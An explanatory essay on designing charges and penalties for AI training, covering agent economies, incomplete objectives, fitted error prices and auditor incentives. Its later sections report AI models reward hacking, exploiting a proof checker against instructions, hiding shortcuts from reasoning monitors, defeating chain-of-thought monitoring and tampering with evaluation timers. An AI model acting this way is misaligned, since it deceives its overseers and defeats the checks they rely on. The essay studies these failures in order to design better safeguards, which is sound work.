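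None of these tests removes the payments alone. Payments are switched off during evaluation, when only the auctions and the fixed bids remain, so they can affect the final score only through their earlier effect on which agents survived and reproduced. To isolate that effect, one could keep the auctions, bankruptcies and births but divide each reward equally among the agents that acted. If performance stayed the same, the chain of payments would be unnecessary.

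Changing the size of the payments had modest effects. On MATH, multiplying the rent by 10 lowered the mean from 43.9 to 41.8, multiplying the rewards by 4 lowered it to 40.9, and cutting the rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0. In a scientific research run, descendants of a single executor handled nine of the 11 successful training tasks. The lineage's prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Selection by wealth preserved this lineage, but a simpler rule that copied whichever agents took part in successes might have done so too.

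### Cartels

The bankruptcy rule removes a single agent that always bids more than its turns are worth, but it does not reliably remove a group. Qi and colleagues show that payments within a coalition cancel out, so the coalition's survival depends on its total income from outside. If every group of members that might survive loses money overall, every member eventually goes bankrupt. But a coalition that breaks even or makes a profit overall can persist, and may become a monopoly.

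Suppose agent P pays 5 for a turn and does nothing useful. Agent Q normally pays P 3 for the next turn and makes a profit of 8. P loses 2 per job and should disappear. If Q bids 6 instead of 3, P gains 1 and Q still makes 5. Their combined profit is 6 in both cases, but now both survive. Q is subsidizing P, so P's wealth no longer reflects what P contributes.

Q would be richer without P, so the arrangement works only if something makes Q overpay, such as coordinated prompts. Qi and colleagues tested a different route to monopoly by adding a generalist agent with access to every tool in the finance task. Its family grew briefly and then shrank to one agent, while the specialists multiplied. This suggests that broad access to tools doesn't by itself lead to monopoly, but the test didn't include other agents colluding with the generalist.

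### Training weights on passed-back credit

In October 2026, members of the same research group extended the idea from prompts to weights. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, train three agents with separate weights, which bid for each turn. The agents hold no wealth and cannot go bankrupt. A winning bid is a share between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the later reward goes back to the agent that acted before:

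value at a turn = reward at that turn + (next bid × value at the next turn)

credit for a turn = (1 − own bid) × value at that turn

With three turns, a final reward of 20 and bids of 0.5, the last agent keeps 10 and passes back 10. The middle agent keeps 5 and passes back 5. The first keeps 2.5, and the system discards the remaining 2.5. Each agent then updates its weights by reinforcement learning, using its credit as the reward.

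The agents learn their bids differently. When at least two agents bid for a turn, the system can return to that moment, sample a lower bid from the winner, and let the runner-up act instead. It runs both versions to the end and trains the original winner to prefer whichever bid led to the higher total reward. This resembles the reruns in Chen and colleagues' C3 method. Because agents learn to bid from the team's reward and not from their own income, they lack the usual motive for distorting a price.

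Xu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning of a single agent, using the same amount of training computation. On new test cases, the three agents scored 41.5 at making an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft, compared with 20.3 for the single agent, and 1.23 compared with 0.52 at robot navigation. They answered 21% of research questions correctly, compared with 9% for the single agent. Training the bids and training the actions each improved the Minecraft score, which was 15.4 with neither trained, 21.5 with only the bids trained, and 27.2 with only the actions trained.

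This work tests the effect of the payments, which *Economy of Minds* does not. In Minecraft training, the full method reached a reward of about 42. When random numbers replaced the bids in the credit formula, but bids still decided who acted, the reward was about 31. When agents took turns and received ordinary discounted rewards, it was about 15. Using bids to choose who acts therefore appears to account for more of the gain than using them to divide the credit, but the division matters too. Random shares are a weak baseline because they add noise as well as removing information, and a fixed share would have been a harder test. The standard error on the Minecraft test score was nearly 6, so the 11-point difference is only a rough estimate.

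### Credit as information

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that backpropagation correctly does what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Both pass credit back along a chain, but backpropagation calculates how a small change in each part would have changed the result, whereas a bucket brigade pays whichever part came before. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect the two methods. If the order of trades is fixed and every agent's output is differentiable with respect to its inputs, an agent can calculate what to offer for its inputs by multiplying the prices of its outputs by the rate at which the inputs change them. This calculation is the chain rule, and it yields the same kind of gradient price as Grassi's mechanism. Internal markets are more useful where there are no gradients to follow, as with agents that differ only in their prompts.

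Demski also explains why credit is harder to assign for actions than for predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the learner sees what happened and can adjust towards it, but a disappointing reward doesn't show which of the learner's earlier actions caused it or what a different action would have earned. To work this out, the learner needs a model, even if the model predicts only future reward.

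The essay conjectures that learning to act may require two layers, one that learns to predict and one that uses those predictions to choose. The first needs protection from the second, because parasites can grow wherever the pursuit of reward can alter the estimates of what deserves reward. In an internal economy, a bid belongs to both layers because it predicts what a state is worth and also buys a turn. Bubbles arise when a component can win turns with a prediction that costs it nothing to get wrong. Xu and colleagues separate the two jobs by training bids on reruns, but this works only because they can restore the environment to an earlier moment, and the essay counts such access to a simulator as already having a good model.

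Some alignment researchers think credit matters at least as much for the information it carries as for the incentive it gives. Components that share one goal still have to learn which of them should act next and which earlier step was worth repeating, and a price summarizes this in a single number. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this view, since their agents had no private interest in the bids and still learned better from informative shares than from random ones.

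The opposing argument is that the two roles can be separated only when the components' interests agree. Once wealth decides which components survive, a component gains from overstating its own contribution, which makes the prices that others rely on less accurate. A designer who can rerun the task can avoid this by training bids on the team's reward. Without reruns, wealth is an easier signal to obtain, but the designer must watch for bubbles and cartels. In both cases, the payments also pass any error in the outside reward back to the components.

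## Tying the charge to what the designer cares about

If the meter leaves out a harm, the charge won't reflect it, even with a better price or a longer chain of payments. No known method guarantees that metered cost equals true cost, but theory shows when the gap between them does damage, and several systems from 2026 try to narrow it.

### What an incomplete meter costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several features of the world but gives an optimiser an objective that includes only some of them. The designer prefers more of every feature, but limited resources force trade-offs. A component's payoff after charges is an objective of this kind, because it includes only the component's income and the harms it is charged for.

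Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so the best total is 20, with each feature at 5. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If these two start at 2 and the other two at 6, the total is 16. As the optimiser raises revenue and engagement, the total can climb to 20. But the objective is highest when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start. They found that the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of features they put in the objective.

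While a feature omitted from the objective is above its minimum, the optimiser can improve the objective by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources on a feature the objective includes. So if the process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum.

In the example the loss is limited, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which it has no limit. The first, a compactness condition, is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level the designer might name. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Under these conditions, full optimisation of any incomplete objective eventually brings true value below any given level. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, so a component that stops learning early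 may do only good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work. If the optimiser keeps every omitted feature at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a gain in true value. But this requires protecting features that nobody has listed.

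Alternatively, the designer can revise the objective at regular intervals. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because the optimiser might sharply lower an omitted feature for a tiny gain before the first revision. The proof therefore assumes that the optimiser wastes nothing and lowers an omitted feature only to raise a mentioned one. The designer then picks the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the true value gained per unit of resources. Small improvements in that objective always raise true value. In the example, a feature at 2 is three times as sensitive as one at 6, so the designer should start with revenue and engagement. The designer should stop once all four features reach 5, because their sensitivities are then equal.

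Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each revision, the designer mentions the most and least sensitive features and keeps the rest fixed. If returns diminish smoothly, the process converges on the best possible state. To apply this to a cost-feedback loop, the designer has to update the meter before the component has changed much and know which harms currently matter most.

### When a weaker charge is better

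The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a related conclusion about pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They model workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure, and show that a fixed wage can be better than pay tied to the measured duties. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

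The server illustrates the extreme case. Suppose component A has 10 units of time to divide between finishing jobs promptly and checking the results. The value to the whole system is the product of the two amounts, so unchecked results are worthless. Without a charge, A has no reason to prefer either duty, and if it follows an instruction to split its time equally, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. Suppose the designer then charges A for late jobs, the only thing the meter records. Any charge, however small, gives A a reason to move all its time to promptness, which reduces the value to zero.

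Usually the duties compete less completely, and some incentive is still worthwhile. For an agent that doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

best reward rate = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured duty, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured duty, and k is how much of the unmeasured duty each extra unit of the measured one displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and k is 0.5, the best rate is 1, a third of what the measured duty is worth. If k is 1, the best rate is −1, and the designer should discourage a useful activity because it crowds out a more useful one. If the duties support each other, k is negative and the rate should be above 3.

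This argument for weak incentives relies on workers doing some unmeasured work willingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and follow the employer's wishes when they are indifferent. A language model may have comparable habits from earlier training, but a component that starts from random weights has none, so removing the charge doesn't make it do the neglected work.

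The paper offers two other options. An employer can restrict what workers do instead of paying them to do something else, much as a designer could require a check on every result without grading the checks. An employer can also put the easily measured duties in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives in the first job don't draw effort from the second. On the server, one component would run the jobs under a steep charge for lateness, and another would check the results.

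### Fitting prices to outcomes

When a task has a clear result, the designer can use that result to decide which mistakes to charge for and how much. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such method, FAULT, in which a language model diagnoses its own errors and a statistical fit to task outcomes sets the charge for each type of error.

The method addresses a weakness of group-based reinforcement learning. In the common algorithm GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. This happened in 59% to 64% of groups of eight attempts at household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. When the results do differ, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, even steps that did not affect the result.

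Before training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed 2,880 ALFWorld attempts, and Zhu and colleagues turned its findings into a fixed list of error types. They then taught the smaller model they were training to write similar diagnoses. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model works alone and lists its errors after each attempt. Each entry gives the error's type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any entry whose quotation doesn't match. This check catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

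The fit then asks which error rates best explain why some attempts at a task succeeded and others failed. With one success, one failure and a single error type, the model assigns the observed result this probability:

e^(β × rate in the success) ÷ [e^(β × rate in the success) + e^(β × rate in the failure)]

If the successful attempt had errors in 10% of its steps and the failed one in 30%, a β of −5 gives the observed result a probability of 73%. The fit finds the β for each error type that makes the observed results most likely, with adjustments that keep small samples from producing extreme values. It compares only attempts at the same task, so a task's difficulty doesn't make an error type look more harmful. A type with a negative β gets a charge proportional to the size of β, with the largest charge set to 1. A type with a positive β gets a charge of zero, so no error earns a reward.

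Leaving out a small extra weight on the first error, the penalty for an attempt is

score = sum of (price × error rate), at most 1

penalty = strength × score, at most 90% of the gap between the rewards for success and failure

Suppose an attempt of 20 steps contains two errors priced at 1 and one priced at 0.5. Its score is 2.5 ÷ 20 = 0.125, so a strength of 40 gives a penalty of 5. The method splits the penalty into 2, 2 and 1 for the three cited steps.

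Four features of the design keep the charge tied to outcomes. One is a cap on the penalty, which preserves the order of results. In ALFWorld a success earns 10 and a failure 0, so the penalty is capped at 9 and every step of a success scores above every step of a failure. The cap matters because successful attempts also contain errors, and about 62% of them received a penalty, but it limited the penalty in only 56 of 20,480 attempts.

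FAULT charges for error rates because long attempts accumulate more errors, so a charge for each error would reward a model just for stopping early. However, a model can lower its error rate by adding harmless steps. Attempts in ALFWorld showed no sign of this padding, averaging 12 steps late in training under FAULT, compared with about 22 under GRPO.

The method also excludes the diagnosis text from the reinforcement learning update. Otherwise the model could raise its reward by reporting fewer errors. This protection is incomplete because the same weights produce both actions and diagnoses, so an update to one can alter the other.

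Finally, the method refits its prices to the results of recent attempts every ten updates. It never scores a batch with prices fitted to that batch's own results. The penalty fades to zero by the last update, leaving the task outcome as the main signal.

### How well the fitted charges worked

FAULT found a usable difference in 95% of ALFWorld groups, compared with 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO, which also compares steps taken in similar situations. These figures measure how much the diagnoses differ before FAULT applies the strength of the penalty. FAULT's coverage was 85% when measured by the penalties, but neither this figure nor the 95% measures whether the diagnoses were right.

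A test of where the penalties fell gives better evidence. Another language model read 300 failed attempts from FAULT's training and marked the earliest step in each whose correction would probably have prevented the failure. Zhu and colleagues ranked the steps by penalty and averaged the reciprocal of the marked step's rank, allowing an error of one step. A score of 1 would mean that the largest penalty always fell on or next to the marked step. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO scored 0.303 on a separate set of 300 failures, and random ranking scored 0.266. The marks are a model's judgments, though, and when the same model relabelled 48 attempts, its new mark was within one step of the old one only 75% of the time.

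The table gives results in percent for a model with 4 billion parameters. GRPO and GiGPO started from the same diagnosis-trained model as FAULT. SEED is a rival method that trains on written lessons from past attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop exact purchases | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6 | 82.2 | 66.4 | 45.7 |
| GiGPO | 80.6 | 83.5 | 68.0 | 46.5 |
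| SEED | 84.3 | 86.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 | 43.8 |

FAULT had its largest lead in ALFWorld, where attempts can last 30 steps. It came last of the four on search questions, where attempts last at most four steps and the final reward already comes soon after any mistake. It also made fewer exact purchases than SEED in the shopping task WebShop, possibly because it trained on a score that gives credit for partial matches. Each result comes from a single training run.

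The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of refitting the prices. A version that kept its initial prices and had no cap solved 89.6% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, two fewer than the full method. Most of the gain may come from simply charging for diagnosed errors.

### Why a fitted price is not a causal cost

Zhu and colleagues describe their prices as predictive associations. A negative β means that attempts with more of a given error failed more often, but it doesn't show that preventing the error would have led to success.

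Some errors are symptoms of earlier mistakes. Suppose a model gives up early only when it has already lost track of the task. Giving up will predict failure almost perfectly and receive a high charge, but a model that learns to carry on will still have lost track of the task. The charge should have gone to the earlier mistake. The fit can also set the charge for a harmful error too low by attributing the damage to something else.

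FAULT's own prices include a probable case of this second kind. "Search-state amnesia", which means searching places the model has already checked, was the most common priced error in training, but its first price was zero because its β was slightly positive. At the first refit during training, its β became the most negative of all. The initial fit had included the length of each attempt as a separate variable, and successes were shorter than failures in 1,085 of 1,107 comparisons. Repeated searching hurts by using up steps, so the length term probably absorbed the harm. The later fits left length out, but they also used data from different attempts and a different diagnoser, so the omission may not explain the whole change.

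Refitting corrected the charge here, but more data alone does not show that an association is causal. If giving up always follows confusion, a thousand more attempts will show the same pattern whether or not confusion is the cause.

### Discovering what to charge for

FAULT adjusts its prices but keeps a fixed list of priced errors, and only logs errors that fall outside its list of types. The penalty-writing method of Baldo and colleagues, called Dynalize and also from October 2026, keeps the price fixed and changes the list. It is meant for tasks such as counselling and fiction, which have no clear success or failure to fit prices to:

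training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties triggered

Every five training steps, the model that writes the penalties receives 32 recent outputs, labelled by whether training is reinforcing or discouraging them. It focuses on the reinforced ones and can add one penalty at a time, provided the habit it penalizes appears in responses to at least two different prompts. The method removes a penalty once none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

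Many of the habits are harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Under penalties, rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while common ones declined but persisted, so their penalties stayed active.

| Final result | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
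|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing benchmark | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The reward model ranked both pairs in the opposite order, so a designer who looked only at the training signal would have chosen the wrong model.

An alternative is to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling, supplementing the original 30,000 or so pairs of answers with about 15,000 that showed the discovered habits. When they trained a new model with the repaired reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the new model's habits were new. The repaired reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original, so the accuracy test did not reveal either failure. The experiment covers only one round of repair. Further rounds might do better, but each requires retraining the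 reward model and then the policy.

Dynalize resembles the regular revisions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and similarly depends on timing. It can act only after a habit has appeared in several outputs. It also gives every penalty the same weight, whether the habit is a verbal tic or bad clinical advice.

### The auditor's incentives

A meter that learns has a payoff of its own. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic of deterrence. Suppose a component gains V from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one, and that violating and complying take equal effort. It does better to comply if

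probability of detection ≥ V ÷ (V + L)

If V and L are both 10, the auditor has to catch half of all violations. If L rises to 40, catching a fifth is enough. A designer who controls the inspection rate can therefore lower it by raising the penalty.

The calculation changes when the auditor decides how often to inspect. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a solver that may violate and an auditor that may inspect, each learning from its own reward. The solver gains Ω from a violation and loses a penalty if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, pays a cost for each inspection, and pays an extra cost when it inspects an honest answer. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone when

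inspection rate = Ω ÷ penalty

honest rate = (catch reward − inspection cost) ÷ (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

The penalty doesn't appear in the second line. Suppose Ω is 2, the penalty is 4, a catch earns 8, an inspection costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2. The auditor then inspects 50% of answers, and the solver is honest 70% of the time. If the designer doubles the penalty, inspections fall to 25% but the solver is still honest 70% of the time, so uncaught violations rise from 15% of all answers to 22.5%. To make the solver more honest, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the catch reward from 8 to 18 brings the honest rate to 85%.

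These numbers apply at a balance point that learners may never reach. Agarwal and colleagues note that learners don't generally converge to it, so the two rates can keep shifting. The effect also depends on the auditor choosing its own inspection rate. If the designer fixed that rate at 50%, doubling the penalty would make every violation unprofitable on average. The designer would then run many inspections of honest answers, and would still need to give the auditor a reason to inspect carefully.

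The paper's own remedy is to keep changing the rewards. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor could submit one test meant to make the program fail. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results on separate problems. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all samples, whereas they ended at about 60% under three comparison methods.

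The improvement only partly carried over to LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming problems. The solver submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it abstained much more often and solved fewer tasks. It did worse than the original model by the designer's own scoring of outcomes. These results come from single training runs, and the controller relied on tests that showed whether each answer was correct. Without such tests, the audit can be wrong. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal inspection policies but leaves the problem of noisy or partial verification open.

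### Checks a designer can run

The most useful check is a measure of true cost that never enters the reward. If the metered cost falls while this measure gets worse, the component is probably exploiting the meter. On the server, a drop in total earnings would reveal the unmetered side queue. The benchmarks in the Dynalize experiments served the same purpose.

A held-out measure should also be independent of the system that assigns the charge. GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote Dynalize's penalties, also graded the main counselling benchmark, so the policy might have learned to produce whatever that model scores highly. Baldo and colleagues repeated the grading with other models. With Kimi-K3, the final scores were 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without, a larger gap than with GLM 5.2.

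Before training, the designer can test the meter on cases with known answers. Zhu and colleagues tested their diagnoser on 200 attempts held out from its training, using GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses as the reference.

| Test | Result | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Reported errors that were correct | 0.81 | at least 0.75 |
| Reference errors that it found | 0.56 | at least 0.50 |
| Main error located within two steps | 0.48 | at least 0.60 |
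| Reports outside the fixed list | 0.31 | at most 0.10 |

The diagnoser failed the last two tests, and the first two only show that it agrees with another model. Training with its diagnoses still improved ALFWorld results, so an imperfect meter can be useful. Given the failed tests, the designer has most reason to doubt the diagnoser's judgment of where an error occurred.

A meter can also get worse as the component changes. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by testing 17 versions of the model saved during training. The share of reference errors it found rose from 0.66 to 0.71, and reported errors outside the reference list fell from 0.32 to 0.16. The model was apparently not learning to overlook its own errors, although its detection of rare types could have declined even as the average rose. If the auditor is learning, a designer could mix in answers with planted errors to measure how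 many it misses and to give it something to catch even when the solver is honest.

Setting the charge for an error requires a causal test of how much the error lowers the success rate. The designer can return to the moment before a cited error, let the model continue once with the error and once with a corrected step, and repeat this many times. The difference in success rates estimates the error's effect in that situation. Like the reruns in C3, this works only if the environment can return to an earlier state. Large effects take fewer reruns to detect. If a correction raises success from 20% to 50%, about 20 reruns of each kind make the difference about two standard errors. A rise from 20% to 25% takes about 550 of each kind. A designer can therefore test the few error types that lower success the most, but probably not the whole list.

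Even if the designer knows how much harm an error causes, they can't predict from that alone what charging for it will do, because the component may respond by changing something other than the error. To find out, the designer has to train otherwise identical copies with and without the charge and compare them on the held-out measure.

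## How components cut the charge without cutting the harm

The update step reinforces any change that lowers a component's charge, whether or not the change reduces harm. The component may move the harm, hide it, change the meter's reading or leave someone else to bear the consequences. It may also give up work that was worth doing. The table sorts these responses by the weakness in the loop that makes each one possible.

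| Response | Weakness in the loop | Example on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the harm | The meter covers only some channels | Jobs run through an unmetered side queue |
| Concealing it | The meter relies on evidence that the component produces | A component reports less load than it runs |
| Altering the meter | The component can change the reading | A component resets the load counter |
| Shifting it to others or into the future | The charge covers only some victims, or a limited period | An outside user or next week's jobs suffer the slowdown |
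| Avoiding useful work | The charge is too high or ignores what the action achieves | A component drops jobs worth more than the harm they do |

Only over-avoidance (last row) lowers the true cost, and it also lowers G. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking more coarsely, into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the learning environment has too few constraints. Designers can repair a flawed signal by changing what it rewards, and they can tighten a loose environment by fixing bugs or enforcing limits that were only implicit. The paper describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy. The server's side queue, for example, is both a gap in the meter and a route that the operator could have closed.

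Many of the documented cases involve a reward for passing a check instead of a charge for failing one. The incentive is the same, since either way the component gains by changing the check's result, even if the harm remains.

### The cheapest evasion caps the price

Suppose A and B can hide load from the meter, and hiding uses up 0.5 of value per unit, perhaps in extra computing. With the Pigouvian charge of 2.5, a component loses 2.5 for each metered unit but only 0.5 for each hidden one, so both components hide everything. A's marginal gain is then 14.5 − 2x − 0.5y, which reaches zero when each component runs a load of 5.8. The jobs are worth 73.08 in total, but hiding 11.6 units uses up 5.8 of that and leaves 67.28, compared with 72 when there was no charge.

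An adjusting price wastes less, but the operator is less likely to notice the problem. If the loop aims for a metered load of 10, the price rises from zero as before, and it keeps rising while it is below 0.5, because the components hide nothing and the meter reads more than 11.6. Once the price passes 0.5, they hide everything, the meter reads zero, and the price falls. It settles near 0.5, where hiding a unit costs the same as paying for it. The meter then reads 10 on average, while the true load is 11.6. Total value is 72.28, because the components hide only 1.6 units. An operator who mistook 0.5 for the shadow price of a true load of 10 would conclude that the limit hardly mattered.

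At either setting, another unit of load costs a component only 0.5. A component pays the price or the cost of its cheapest evasion, whichever is lower, so raising the price above the cost of evasion doesn't reduce the load any further. The load depends on the cost of evading the charge on the next unit. If each component could hide only its first three units, the next one would still cost 2.5, and both loads would fall to 5, though the components would waste a total of 3 on hiding.

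Making hiding a little harder can lower the total. If hiding costs 2 per unit and the price is still 2.5, the components hide their entire load and run 5.2 each. They slow each other down less, but they spend 20.8 on hiding, and the total drops to 54.08. Once hiding costs more than 2.5, they stop hiding, and the total rises to 75. A designer who can't make hiding that expensive should lower the price. When hiding costs 0.5, a fixed price just below 0.5 leads the components to run about 5.8 each and hide nothing, and the total is about 73.

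Evasion can also become much easier when one component finds a method and others copy it. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, with instructions not to cheat. They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the discovery spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the checker began to accept solutions to the remaining problems. The researchers classed 9% of the agents as deliberate exploiters. Another 5% held back until they saw others getting ahead, 62% never noticed the flaw, and 24% refused to use it.

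### Moving to what the meter misses

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using rewards from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A complete set, which played no part in the reward, measured whether the programs worked. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while on the complete tests it peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

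When about 40% of the model's solutions were hacks, meaning that they passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, the researchers copied the model and kept training each copy with two of the three loopholes closed. They did not tell the copies about the change. After 60 more training steps, hacks through the remaining loophole made up 49% to 61% of solutions, depending on which one was open, and 85% to 91% of all hacks. Closing two loopholes had mainly redirected the hacking. Each copy's ability to explain the open loophole when asked rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did, so a designer who asked could have had some warning.

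A component can also respond by changing something its charge doesn't measure. The model in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) can replace two or three written steps of reasoning with one compressed block. In the last stage of training, a charge on uncompressed steps rose whenever the compressed share of the reasoning fell below a target of 73%. That share fell only from 75% to 67%, but three-step blocks fell from 44.5% to 9% of the total, while two-step blocks rose from 30% to 58%. As a result, the average position in the reasoning covered 1.8 steps instead of 2.2, a change the charge did not register. Accuracy improved during reinforcement learning, so the exchange may have been worthwhile.

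### Charging the evidence of an act

Language models that reason in writing often mention a shortcut before they take it, so their reasoning is useful evidence of shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Anyone who read only the reasoning would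 have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

A charge on the evidence of an act, rather than on the act itself, misses every act that leaves no trace. Suppose a shortcut earns a model 3 points more than an honest solution, and each mention of a shortcut carries a charge of 5. A shortcut mentioned once then earns 2 points less than honest work, but a silent one still earns 3 more. Training therefore discourages the open shortcut and leaves the silent one as the best choice. If the charge applied to the shortcut itself, both kinds would earn 2 points less than honest work, which would then be the best choice. Charging for mentions also makes the model's reasoning less useful to anyone who monitors the finished model, because the reasoning no longer mentions shortcuts.

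*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that penalising written reasoning can improve behaviour under light training pressure but leads to concealment under heavy pressure. Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi. It uses what the monitors detect to fix weak training environments.

The newsletter also reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Concealment therefore carries a penalty, as it does on the server. The penalty is larger where the model most needs its written reasoning, so monitoring may deter very little on easy tasks.

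Applying the charge only to a model's answers may not fully protect its reasoning. Baldo and colleagues found that habits favoured by their reward model spread from the answers to the reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

### Altering the meter and shifting the cost

A component that can tamper with the meter can lower its charge without hiding the harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model testing, cites cases from the evaluation organisation METR in which models manipulated the timer used to assess their work. The survey warns against pooling such cases into one rate, because their frequency depends on the task and the software around the model. One benchmark found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning. This suggests that the extra training encouraged exploits, but the comparison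 covers only one family of models.

On the server, tampering by one component would also affect the other. If A could reset a shared load counter, a loop that adjusts the price would lower it to zero for both components, and B would raise its load without having tampered with anything.

A component can also reduce its charges by shifting work to someone else. An assistant that is charged for each tool call might ask the user for a fact instead of looking it up. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, used people's preferences between completed tasks to estimate the burden of wasted effort. An unnecessary turn of conversation counted about twice as heavily as an unnecessary tool call, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3 times. By that estimate, an assistant that replaced a call with a question would reduce its charges while roughly doubling the burden.

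The harm can also fall on people outside the system. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that agents in a safety test sent the research organisation Epoch AI 36,411 requests and 487 messages within three hours. However, these agents were pursuing an impossible task, not avoiding a charge.

A component can also shift harm into the future. Suppose A can do a clean-up job that lowers its payoff by 1 this week and prevents a slowdown that would do 3 units of harm next week. If each training episode lasts one week, A gains 1 by skipping the job, and the slowdown shows up in neither its payoff nor the meter reading. The designer could train on longer episodes or charge A for the state it leaves the server in.

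### Giving up useful work

Tool calls and long answers use resources, but they also help a model get things right. The agent in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) can answer a question about a video at once, or first zoom in, look back or wait for more footage. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, a tool is worth using only if

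increase in the chance of a correct answer > charge for the tool

If a correct answer earns 1 and using a tool incurs a charge of 0.15, a tool that raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60% yields a lower average score than guessing. If a wrong answer also carried a penalty of 1, an increase of 7.5 percentage points would offset the charge. A model with little practice gains little from its tools, so a charge that starts too early can stop it from ever learning to use them.

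*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering questions with a search engine could search too much or too little. Without a charge, the model searched in almost every attempt by step 50 of training, and eventually about half of all searches came after it already had enough evidence. A fixed charge per search reduced the number of searches, but accuracy fell below that of the uncharged model, and training collapsed around step 250. The model could answer 12.7% of questions without a search at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, so a charge that suited one stage of training could be wrong for another.

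Charges on length carry a similar risk. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model could cut its reasoning by 90% on simple problems and still answer correctly. But accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed.

The damage probably falls mostly on questions of medium difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length mattered mainly for questions that a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions peaked when answers were close to the average length of the correct ones. The paper also found that rewarding length directly could backfire and produce longer answers or endless repetition.

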